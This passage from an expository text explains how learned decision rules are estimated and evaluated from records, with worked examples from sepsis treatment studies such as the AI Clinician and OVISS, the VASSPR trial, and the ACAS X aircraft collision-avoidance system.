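- Q(s, vasopressor) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83
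- Q(s, fluid), if the decision rule ventilates when needed = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845
- Q(s, fluid), if it never ventilates = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

Fluid is the better choice only if the right decision follows it. A rule that learned these values in a well-equipped hospital could choose the wrong treatment in one that has run out of ventilators.

The best achievable values satisfy an equation that links each decision to the next:

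Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A common algorithm, Q-learning, starts with rough guesses and repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side for each recorded or simulated step. The system then takes the action with the highest value, which needs little computing time when there are few actions. But taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated by chance. For example, if an action appears in only a few records and those patients happened to do well, its estimated value will be too high and the system may prefer it.

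Confounding is also harder to handle in a sequence of treatments. Fluid in the lungs is partly a result of the first treatment and partly a reason for the second. An analyst who ignores it will misjudge the ventilator's effect, because sicker patients get ventilated. But comparing only patients with equally congested lungs would hide some of the harm the fluid did. One solution is to estimate the value of the last decision first and use it to judge the one before. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) extends the doubly robust approach to comparisons between whole treatment sequences. The estimate stays unbiased if, for each sequence, either the models of later outcomes are right at every stage or the models of who gets treated and who drops out of the records are right.

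### When a wrong estimate gives the right decision

To decide whether to act, a system only needs to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the action. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue that researchers should therefore treat estimating effects and making decisions as different tasks.

Suppose treatment raises a patient's chance of survival by two percentage points, and the rule is to treat whenever the estimated effect is above zero. A model that estimates +12 is off by ten points but leads to the right decision, while a model that estimates −1 is off by only three points but leads to the wrong one. Choosing the model with the smaller error would therefore harm this patient. Fernández-Loría and Provost prefer to judge a model by its regret, which is how much worse outcomes are on average under its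 decisions than under the best possible decisions. In this example, regret is two points for the model that estimates −1 and zero for the other.

They also argue that confounded data can be useful. Suppose an action is worth taking only if its effect exceeds one point, and the true effect is three. A small randomized experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of four points, which leads to the right decision 69% of the time if its errors follow a normal distribution. A much larger set of confounded records might give estimates centered on two points with a standard error of half a point, which would lead to the right decision 98% of the time. But if the confounding were a little stronger and the estimates centered on half a point, the decision would be right only 16% of the time, and more data would lower that percentage. Someone who has only the confounded records can't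 tell which case applies.

Fernández-Loría and Provost compared two learned models on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown or withheld an ad at random for almost 14 million users. One model estimated the ad's effect on each user, and the other predicted only who would buy without seeing the ad. Showing the ad to likely buyers produced at least as much benefit for a given cost as targeting by estimated effect. This probably worked because the likely buyers were also the people an ad could sway, and the company knew it had worked because the experiment was randomized. Showing an ad to the wrong person also costs little. In medicine, the patients with the best prognosis may instead be those who gain least from treatment.

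### Accurate predictions that cause harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It uses a model learned from its records to predict six-month survival, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse forecast, but their tumors respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who benefit and goes on treating those who don't.

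Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors, for which radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40%, and half have slow-growing tumors, for which it has no effect on survival. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model forecasts a higher chance of survival for a random survivor than for a random patient who died, with ties counting half.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Average survival | AUC |
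|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Hospital follows the model | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new rule, yet the model looks more accurate than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They proved that it can occur whether the model's original accuracy was high or low, and found in simulations that it does not require extreme treatment effects.

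A hospital can mistake a useful model for a bad one. If a model flags patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, many of the predicted heart attacks never happen. The model's accuracy falls, and a hospital that withdrew it for that reason would lose its benefit to patients.

Checking a model's calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, does not show whether using the model helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and only 20% now survive. A calibration check would detect that change, but successful treatment would also make actual survival differ from the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes, because either treatment stayed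 the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

Coma care has a similar problem. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) describe how doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of it, and the patient then dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction even if the patient could have recovered. A model trained on such records would learn that these patients die. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast. That would recover some overlap if such patients exist and resemble the others.

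What a forecast implies for treatment also depends on how the people in the model's training data were treated. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who sees a forecast that a cancer patient has two months to live. A stronger treatment might help this patient if earlier patients had minimal treatment, but comfort care may be better if they had the strongest treatment available. In their simulations, a single wrong belief was enough to make outcomes worse than with no model, even when the user was perfectly rational and the model had the right form. A designer who lets a forecast automatically trigger an action builds one such belief into every decision.

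### From an estimate to an action

Companies use prescriptive process monitoring to decide when to intervene in a case that is still under way, such as a loan application. In Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues' main example, some applicants have forgotten to send documents, and the bank can either email or phone them. Phoning gets a faster response but costs more, so the bank should phone the applicants for whom a call saves the most time. A system that predicts delays would instead phone the applicants whose cases are running latest, even when a case is late because the employee handling it is busy. A call then takes up more of that employee's time and hardly speeds anything up.

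The method uses past cases to estimate the effect of a call, then ranks a separate set of past cases by estimated effect. For each possible cutoff, such as the top 10% or 30%, it compares applicants who got a call with those who got an email, and calculates the value of the improvement minus the cost of the calls. The bank then picks a cutoff. If it picks the top 30% and the lowest estimated effect in that group is 0.25, the threshold is 0.25. When a new applicant's documents are missing, the system estimates the effect of a call and recommends one if the estimate reaches the threshold.

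A loan decision leaves time for an employee to read the recommendation, but the same design also suits decisions that must be made much faster. The slow steps, estimating effects and choosing a threshold, happen in advance, so the running system only has to apply a fitted model and compare its estimate with the threshold.

An estimate just above the threshold may be there by chance. Shoush and Dumas (2022), in *Intervening With Confidence*, note that uncertain predictions lead to unnecessary interventions. They added predictions with confidence guarantees to existing methods, which increased the net gain on real datasets when resources were limited. A simple rule in the same spirit is to act only if the lower end of the effect's confidence interval is above zero:

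estimated τ(x) − 1.96 × standard error > 0

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval. In the hospital example, the overall effect on survival passes this test, with an interval from 1.6 to 13.4 points. But the intervals for severe patients (−0.6 to 20.6 points) and mild patients (−0.2 to 10.2 points) both include zero, so a system that applied the test to each group would treat nobody. With four times as many patients and the same death rates, both groups would pass. If acting has drawbacks, the lower end should exceed the benefit needed to offset them, instead of zero.

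The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the estimated effect on survival would be −9 points, with an interval from −14 to −4. Because the whole interval is below zero, the system would withhold a treatment that helps. *When to intervene?* (2022), whose method also triggers actions based on estimated effects, notes that unobserved confounders may distort these estimates.

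Requiring the lower end to exceed zero also makes inaction the default, even where inaction is dangerous. The best available estimate for the severe patients is that treatment saves ten more people in every hundred, but under this rule they would go untreated because the evidence falls slightly short of a conventional standard. In such cases, designers have to weigh the expected harm of acting wrongly against the expected harm of failing to act.

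## Testing a decision rule on records of past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one rule, usually the habits of doctors, to try to estimate how a hospital's patients would fare if a different rule chose all their treatment. Even a good estimate of what each action does isn't enough to work this out. Most published examples concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because intensive care units record it in detail. Doctors usually have time to decide how to treat sepsis, but the mathematics is the same for a rule that acts before anyone can respond.

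### Weighting the records

The hospital in the earlier example treated 80% of its severely ill patients and 20% of the others. Suppose it wants to know what would happen under a new rule that treats everyone. Severely ill patients are overrepresented among those it treated, which an analyst can correct by giving each record a weight:

w = π(a | x) / b(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the new rule would take the recorded action *a* for a patient with features *x*, and b(a | x) is the probability that the doctors would. A treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, a treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, and untreated patients count zero. There were 120 deaths among treated severe patients and 5 among treated mild ones. The weighted total is 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175 deaths, or 17.5% of the 1,000 patients, the same figure that standardizing by severity gave.

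With a series of decisions, the probability of a whole record is a product. It starts with the probability of the patient's first state. Each step then contributes the probability that the rule takes the recorded action and the probability that the patient moves to the next recorded state. A patient's response to a treatment doesn't depend on who chose it, so the response terms are the same under both rules and cancel when we divide one product by the other. Only the action ratios remain:

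w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The new rule's estimated value is the average, over all records, of each record's total reward G multiplied by its weight. This method, called importance sampling, is right on average if the doctors' probabilities are right, if the doctors sometimes took every action the new rule would take, and if no unmeasured confounder influenced their choices.

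### How many records count

Suppose a hospital has 10,240 records with ten decisions each, and at every step the doctors chose the new rule's action half the time. A record matches the rule at all ten steps with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 records match throughout. Each of them gets a weight of 1,024, and the other 10,230 get zero. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative:

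ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² = (10 × 1,024)² / (10 × 1,024²) = 10

If six of the ten patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 90%. Although the hospital has data on 10,240 patients, this estimate is no more precise than if it had data on only ten.

Ordinary importance sampling can even give impossible results. By chance, 13 records might match instead of 10. If 11 of those patients survived, the estimate would be 11 × 1,024 / 10,240, or 110% survival. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

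V = Σ(w × G) / Σw

This gives 11/13, or 85%, and the estimate can never fall outside the range of recorded outcomes, but it is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome, which reflects the doctors' decisions more than the rule's. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, describe WIS as biased but consistent, meaning the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. In the ten-step example, though, it takes 1,024 new patients to add one useful record.

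Analysts must also estimate the doctors' probabilities, and errors in these estimates multiply from step to step. Suppose the doctors chose the rule's action 50% of the time for the sickest patients, but the analyst estimates 45%. After ten steps, those patients' weights are (0.5/0.45)¹⁰, or about 2.9, times their correct size.

Researchers can make more of the records count toward the result. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) softened each rule so that 10% of the time it chose treatments with the same probabilities as the doctors. In the ten-step example this would raise the effective sample size from 10 to about 27, but the hospital would then be testing a slightly different rule from the one it plans to use. Sun and Tang also capped the weights. For ten decisions their cap works out to about 38, compared with an uncapped weight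 of 1,024 for a full match. A cap keeps a few records from dominating the result, but it also reduces the influence of the records that best match the new rule.

Another option is to learn a rule that rarely departs from current practice. Lee and colleagues did this for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, using 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital. Their rule sorts patients into 60 states. It leaves the decision to doctors in 36 of them, recommends the doctors' majority choice in 22, and clearly departs from it in two. Lee and colleagues estimated that mortality among the patients affected by those departures would fall from 3.8% to 2.2%. Such a rule is easier to test on records, but it has fewer chances to improve on what doctors already do.

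### Filling the gaps with a model

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying weights by estimating Q(s, a) for the new rule. The equation resembles the one for Q-learning, except that the next action is the one the new rule would choose, π(s′), instead of the one with the highest value:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

The analyst starts by setting Q to zero everywhere, calculates r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) for every recorded step, fits a model to the results, and repeats with the fitted model as the new Q until the estimates settle. The rule's estimated value is the average, over all patients, of Q for the first action the rule would choose.

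In the ten-step example, about 5,120 records match the rule at any one step, and the method can learn from all of them. In effect, it joins the first hours of one patient's stay to the later hours of another's. This works only if the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, warn of "state aliasing", in which a model can't distinguish between situations that need different treatment. For example, two patients may have the same blood pressure now, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. The model can also be wrong about actions that doctors rarely took, because it has to extrapolate from other cases. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

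Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a Q model. It applies the DR-Learner's correction at each recorded step, working backwards from the last one:

Vₖ = Q(sₖ, π(sₖ)) + wₖ [rₖ + γ Vₖ₊₁ − Q(sₖ, aₖ)]

Here wₖ is the weight for step *k* alone, and the final estimate is the average of V₁ over all patients. As before, only one of the two, the Q model or the doctors' probabilities, has to be right. But the corrections are multiplied by the weights, so large weights are a problem again. Suppose one of the ten matching patients died after the model had predicted an 80% chance of survival at the last step. That error alone would lower the estimate by 0.8 × 1,024 / 10,240, or eight percentage points.

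*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used doubly robust estimation to evaluate a system in which a language model proposes doses and a second model chooses among them. The system's estimated value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 on the reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result. This is somewhat reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. However, both used records of the same patients, so anything missing from those records could bias both estimates.

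### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, made this kind of research well known. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive care stays in a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 from a second database. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. In training, the reward was +100 if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. The team trained 500 candidate models and used weighted importance sampling (WIS) to choose among them. They reported that the chosen rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

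The last finding is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because doctors give the largest vasopressor doses to the sickest patients. Even if a rule always recommended a dose of zero, mortality would be lowest among the patients whose treatment matched it. Choosing the model with the highest estimated value out of 500 also favours models whose value was overestimated by chance, so testing on the second database is important.

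In a 2019 critique, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the doses the AI Clinician would have given to individual patients and argued that its four-hour steps might miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Komorowski and colleagues posted a longer explanation of their methods that year. Three of them also helped write guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, which advise readers to ask whether a system had all the information that influenced the doctors, and how large the effective sample was. In 2022 a group that included Komorowski compared the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions in four hazardous scenarios. The system made fewer hazardous choices in three of them, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The comparison addressed some of the worry about unsafe doses, but it still relied on old records and did not show that patients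 would live longer.

### The length of a time step

Most later sepsis studies copied the four-hour step. A step that long can blur cause and effect. If blood pressure falls at one o'clock, a nurse raises the vasopressor dose at two and the pressure recovers by three, an average over the four hours may show normal pressure and a high dose. The resulting rule also chooses one treatment for the whole period, so it can't react to a crisis that develops within minutes.

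Shorter steps make the rule harder to test, because each patient's record contains more decisions. Suppose the hospital's 10,240 patients each stay for 40 hours, and at each step the doctors choose the new rule's action 80% of the time.

| Step length | Decisions per patient | Records that match throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 3,355 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 1,100 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 118 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 1 |

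The real decline is probably less steep, because doctors often leave a treatment unchanged from one hour to the next, so agreement at one step makes agreement at the next more likely. Sun and Tang found the same pattern when they learned rules from 18,377 intensive care stays, using steps of one, two, four and eight hours. On validation data, effective sample sizes reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

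The researchers converted each rule's actions so that they could test the rule on data with a different step length. Rules learned with one- or two-hour steps were generally the most stable, but the advantage was small. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so the scores are roughly survival percentages. The doctors scored 94.09, and one rule learned and tested with one-hour steps scored 95.82. That rule's interval, 93.47 to 97.90, includes the doctors' score, so the rule may have been no better than the doctors.

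The study also shows that a high score can be misleading. When Sun and Tang tested their rules on two-hour data, the rule with the highest WIS score, 96.88, had an effective sample size of about two. They had tried to prevent this by setting a minimum effective sample size when they chose the rules, but a rule that meets the minimum on one set of patients can fall far below it on another.

### A learned rule for vasopressin

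Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors usually treat first with the vasopressor norepinephrine. They may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but there is little agreement on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start it. In this study, known as OVISS, they derived the rule from the records of 3,608 patients in five California hospitals. They then tested it on the records of another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals across the United States.

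The researchers divided up to 120 hours of each patient's stay into one-hour steps. At each step the rule used the patient's age and other baseline facts, along with 14 changing measurements such as blood pressure and urine output, and decided whether to start vasopressin. It did not choose a dose or decide when to stop. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by Hrishee Vaidya, lists the rewards:

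- −20 points for death
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 for a fall in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure from 0 to 24
- +1 each for lower lactate (a sign of poor circulation when high), a lower norepinephrine dose, or low blood pressure that recovers

The rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than the doctors did, and usually at an earlier stage of illness. These are the results for the 10,217 outside patients, with medians for those who received vasopressin or would have received it under the rule.

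| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours after shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at the time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score at the time | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at the time (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

By WIS, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared hours in which doctors did what the rule advised with hours in which they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors and rule agreed (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). That odds ratio would mean, for example, a death rate of about 35% rather than 40%. Patients also needed dialysis and similar treatments less when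 doctors and rule agreed, but the need for a ventilator did not differ.

The 31 points are hard to interpret because they depend on what the researchers chose to reward. Vaidya notes that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours and one who dies after 44 hours both score 24 points for survival. Murray and colleagues add that small rewards repeated over many hours can outweigh the penalty for death. The results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the components of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps.

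The rule is also hard to test because it departs from practice. Among 2,362 patients for whom both the doctors and the rule chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended. The Bottom Line warns that WIS gives most weight to cases where the rule and the doctors agree, which are probably the clearer ones. The learning method could also select treatments that no doctor had tried for patients in a given state.

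A simple hand-written rule might have done as well as the learned one. Kalimouttou and colleagues reported that the learned rule outperformed three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. But Murray and colleagues argue that those thresholds are too high for a fair comparison and suggest 2 mmol/L and 0.25 µg/kg/min, which would start vasopressin earlier.

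### Could something else explain the lower mortality?

Patients may do better when their doctors happen to agree with a rule, even if the rule's advice has no effect. Suppose a rule recommends starting vasopressin early, but the timing makes no difference. Half the patients get antibiotics quickly, and 25% of them die. The other half get them late, and 50% die. Teams that are quick with antibiotics also tend to start vasopressin early, so their treatment matches the rule for 60% of their patients, compared with 40% for the slower teams. As a result, 35% of patients whose treatment matched the rule die, compared with 40% of the others.

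- Deaths among patients treated as the rule advised: 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35%
- Deaths among the others: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%

The odds ratio is 0.81, the same as in OVISS, although in this example following the rule saves nobody. An analyst who knew when each patient got antibiotics could correct for this bias, but the OVISS model did not include the timing of antibiotics or the source of infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may reflect closer attention to the patient, and ask for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

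Researchers use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. One common measure is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is a rough substitute for the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, and its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46, the figure in the OVISS paper. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were 1.46 times as common when doctors followed the rule and reduced the risk of death by the same ratio. A factor that halved the risk of death would need to be only 1.25 times as common. The same formula applied to the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. These conditions are easy to meet in septic shock, where prompt antibiotics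 and control of the infection matter so much.

The researchers also ran two tests that should have found no effect. In one, they found no significant relationship between agreement with the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. But late antibiotics would cause deaths in both odd and even hours, so this test could not have detected their effect.

A second kind of sensitivity analysis changes the weights directly. In the ten-step example, six of the ten matching patients survived. If a hidden factor could multiply or divide the odds that the doctors chose the rule's action by up to 1.5 at each step, the true probability of that choice could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the weight for one step anywhere from 1.67 to 2.5. Over ten steps, one patient's weight could be 58 times another's. If the hidden factor always pushed in the same direction, the estimated survival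 rate could be anything from 3% to 99%. This is an extreme case, but it shows that hidden confounding too weak to matter much in one decision can make an evaluation of ten decisions almost useless.

### Randomized trials of vasopressin

Earlier randomized trials gave little reason to expect a large benefit. VASST, a double-blind trial of 778 patients published in 2008, compared adding vasopressin with using norepinephrine alone and found no significant difference in mortality overall. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which patients given these drugs had 0.95 times the comparison group's risk of death, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. They consider the OVISS result better than they would expect from this evidence.

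However, those trials did not settle when to start vasopressin. According to NEJM Clinician, patients in VASST who received it began on average 11.9 hours after they qualified for the trial, much later than they usually would have under the OVISS rule. Patients with less severe shock also seemed to benefit more, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The VASSPR trial tested when to start vasopressin in septic shock. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two hand-written rules. In some months nurses started vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and in the others they waited until 0.4. A random draw decided which rule each hospital used first. Doctors could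 depart from either rule if they thought a patient needed something else.

*JAMA* published the results of VASSPR online on October 14, 2026. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) gives 28-day mortality among the 3,959 patients as 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one. Assuming the two groups were about the same size and ignoring the grouping of patients by hospital, the 95% interval for the difference runs from mortality about four percentage points lower with the lower threshold to two points higher. The lower threshold did change treatment. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43% under the higher one. Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports that starting vasopressin earlier did not shorten hospital stays.

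VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, not the learned rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. The rule might still help if it identifies the patients who benefit from an early start. But it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, typically at a norepinephrine dose between the two VASSPR thresholds, so following it would largely mean giving the drug earlier and more often. The trial found no clear benefit when whole hospitals did this. A smaller benefit remains possible, and only a trial of the learned rule could show whether its choice of patients adds any benefit.

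### Better than doctors on average, but not in complex cases

A rule can also do badly in some cases even when its average result is good. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a learned system that finds the 100 most similar situations in past records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. They trained it on 21,065 patients with probable sepsis and used WIS to evaluate it on another 6,928.

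Overall, the system's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.61. In complex cases it scored below the doctors, by 2.98 points for patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems and by 1.43 points when the plausible treatments differed widely. Both intervals include zero, so the system may not really be worse than doctors in these cases, but it did significantly worse relative to them than in other cases. High SOFA scores alone made no such difference, which suggests that the problem was complexity and not simply severe illness.

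In the second part of the study, 228 critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the system's recommended treatment, a short list of options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

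| | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment instead, for example accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues think some physicians reconsidered the case because they disagreed with the system.

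The expert ratings are a substitute for patients' outcomes, and the six cases were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not apply to sepsis care in general. But the relevant figure for a system that acts alone is 31.8%, the share of decisions that would have been optimal if physicians had always followed its recommendation. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, which gave them time to improve on poor advice. If the system had to act before anyone could review its choice, its mistakes in these cases would affect the patient, even though its average score on past records was better than the doctors'.

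## Testing by simulation, silent running, randomized trial and later use

A decision rule that scores well on old records is worth testing further, but the score doesn't show what happens when the rule is used to make decisions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) orders the evidence a learned rule needs into six levels.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
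|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the mathematical problem match the medical one? | Clinicians' review of states, actions and rewards |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Checks for overlap, confounding and missing data |
| Estimation | Does the rule improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with intervals |
| Stress testing | Does it still work when conditions change? | Subgroups, hidden confounding, worst cases |
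| Prospective study | Does it help in actual care? | Silent running, randomized trials, controlled rollout |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeated audits |

Most research on reinforcement learning in healthcare remains in the early stages of testing, according to Zhao, and the OVISS rule for vasopressin still has no trial of its own. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 417 studies, also lists too little prospective validation among the main obstacles to use. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence should be required. By that standard, systems that act before anyone can stop them need the most evidence.

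The sequence from simulation to later use is a proposal from a narrative review, and Zhao offers no data on whether systems that complete it are safer. The order still makes sense, because the early tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, while only the later ones show the effects of the system's own actions.

### Computing a collision-avoidance rule

Aviation has relied on simulation for longer than medicine has. TCAS, the system on both aircraft at Überlingen, uses hand-written if-then rules. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and assumes the pilot responds after five seconds. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers instead. Engineers compute the table from a model of how aircraft move, rather than writing the rule by hand or deriving it from records of past instructions.

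*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the table used for instructions to climb or descend. The table gives the expected penalty of every possible instruction for each combination of five facts: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. A collision carries a very high penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a small one to discourage needless alarms.

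The computation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. In a small example with invented penalties of 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an instruction, state A and state B are two situations one step before closest approach.

| | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of telling the pilot to climb |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 5% risk: 50 | 1% risk: 10 + 10 = 20 |
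| State B | 0.5% risk: 5 | 0.1% risk: 1 + 10 = 11 |

The best choice is to climb in state A, at a cost of 20, and to do nothing in state B, at a cost of 5. One step earlier, the system is in a state that leads to A or B with equal probability if it does nothing. The expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5. If an immediate climb would leave a 0.6% risk, its cost is 6 + 10 = 16, so the system should wait.

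A simplified version of the rule, shown by Katz and colleagues, follows the same pattern. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and some time remains, it gives no instruction until it is clearer which one will end up higher. It also gives no instruction when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, because the intervention effect is then zero.

In flight, the sensors can't determine the aircraft's state with certainty. If the probability is 70% for A and 30% for B, the system weights the penalties by those probabilities: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 = 36.5 for doing nothing, and 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 11 = 17.3 for climbing. Climbing has the lower average penalty, so the system tells the pilot to climb. Looking up and averaging the penalties takes very little computing.

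### Testing it on modelled encounters

To test collision-avoidance systems, researchers built models of how aircraft behave near each other from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Each model draws the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, then draws how they change from moment to moment. Testers run the encounters with and without the system and count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

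In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had the system, and by a factor of about 62 when both had it and both crews followed its instructions.

Testers can simulate the same encounter twice, once with an instruction and once without, and see both potential outcomes, which no set of records can show. But both outcomes come from the model, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions about pilots and aircraft.

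Rare failures are hard to find even in simulation. Katz and colleagues note that reliably estimating a one-in-a-billion probability of near collision takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur. If testers draw one kind of encounter 1,000 times as often as it occurs, they count each one as a thousandth. Off-policy evaluation applies the same correction to patient records. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way the system could fail.

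Flight tests then check the simulation. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. The aircraft stayed safely apart, so the tests could reveal faults in the system and the simulator but could not measure collision risk. A later nine-month evaluation, in which pilots used the system during ordinary operations across the United States, led to changes in its traffic warnings and its tracking of other aircraft.

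### What formal verification proved

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, took up more than 2 GB, which raised concern that it might not fit on certified flight computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in less than 3 MB. But a network can give a wrong answer for inputs that fall between the tested ones.

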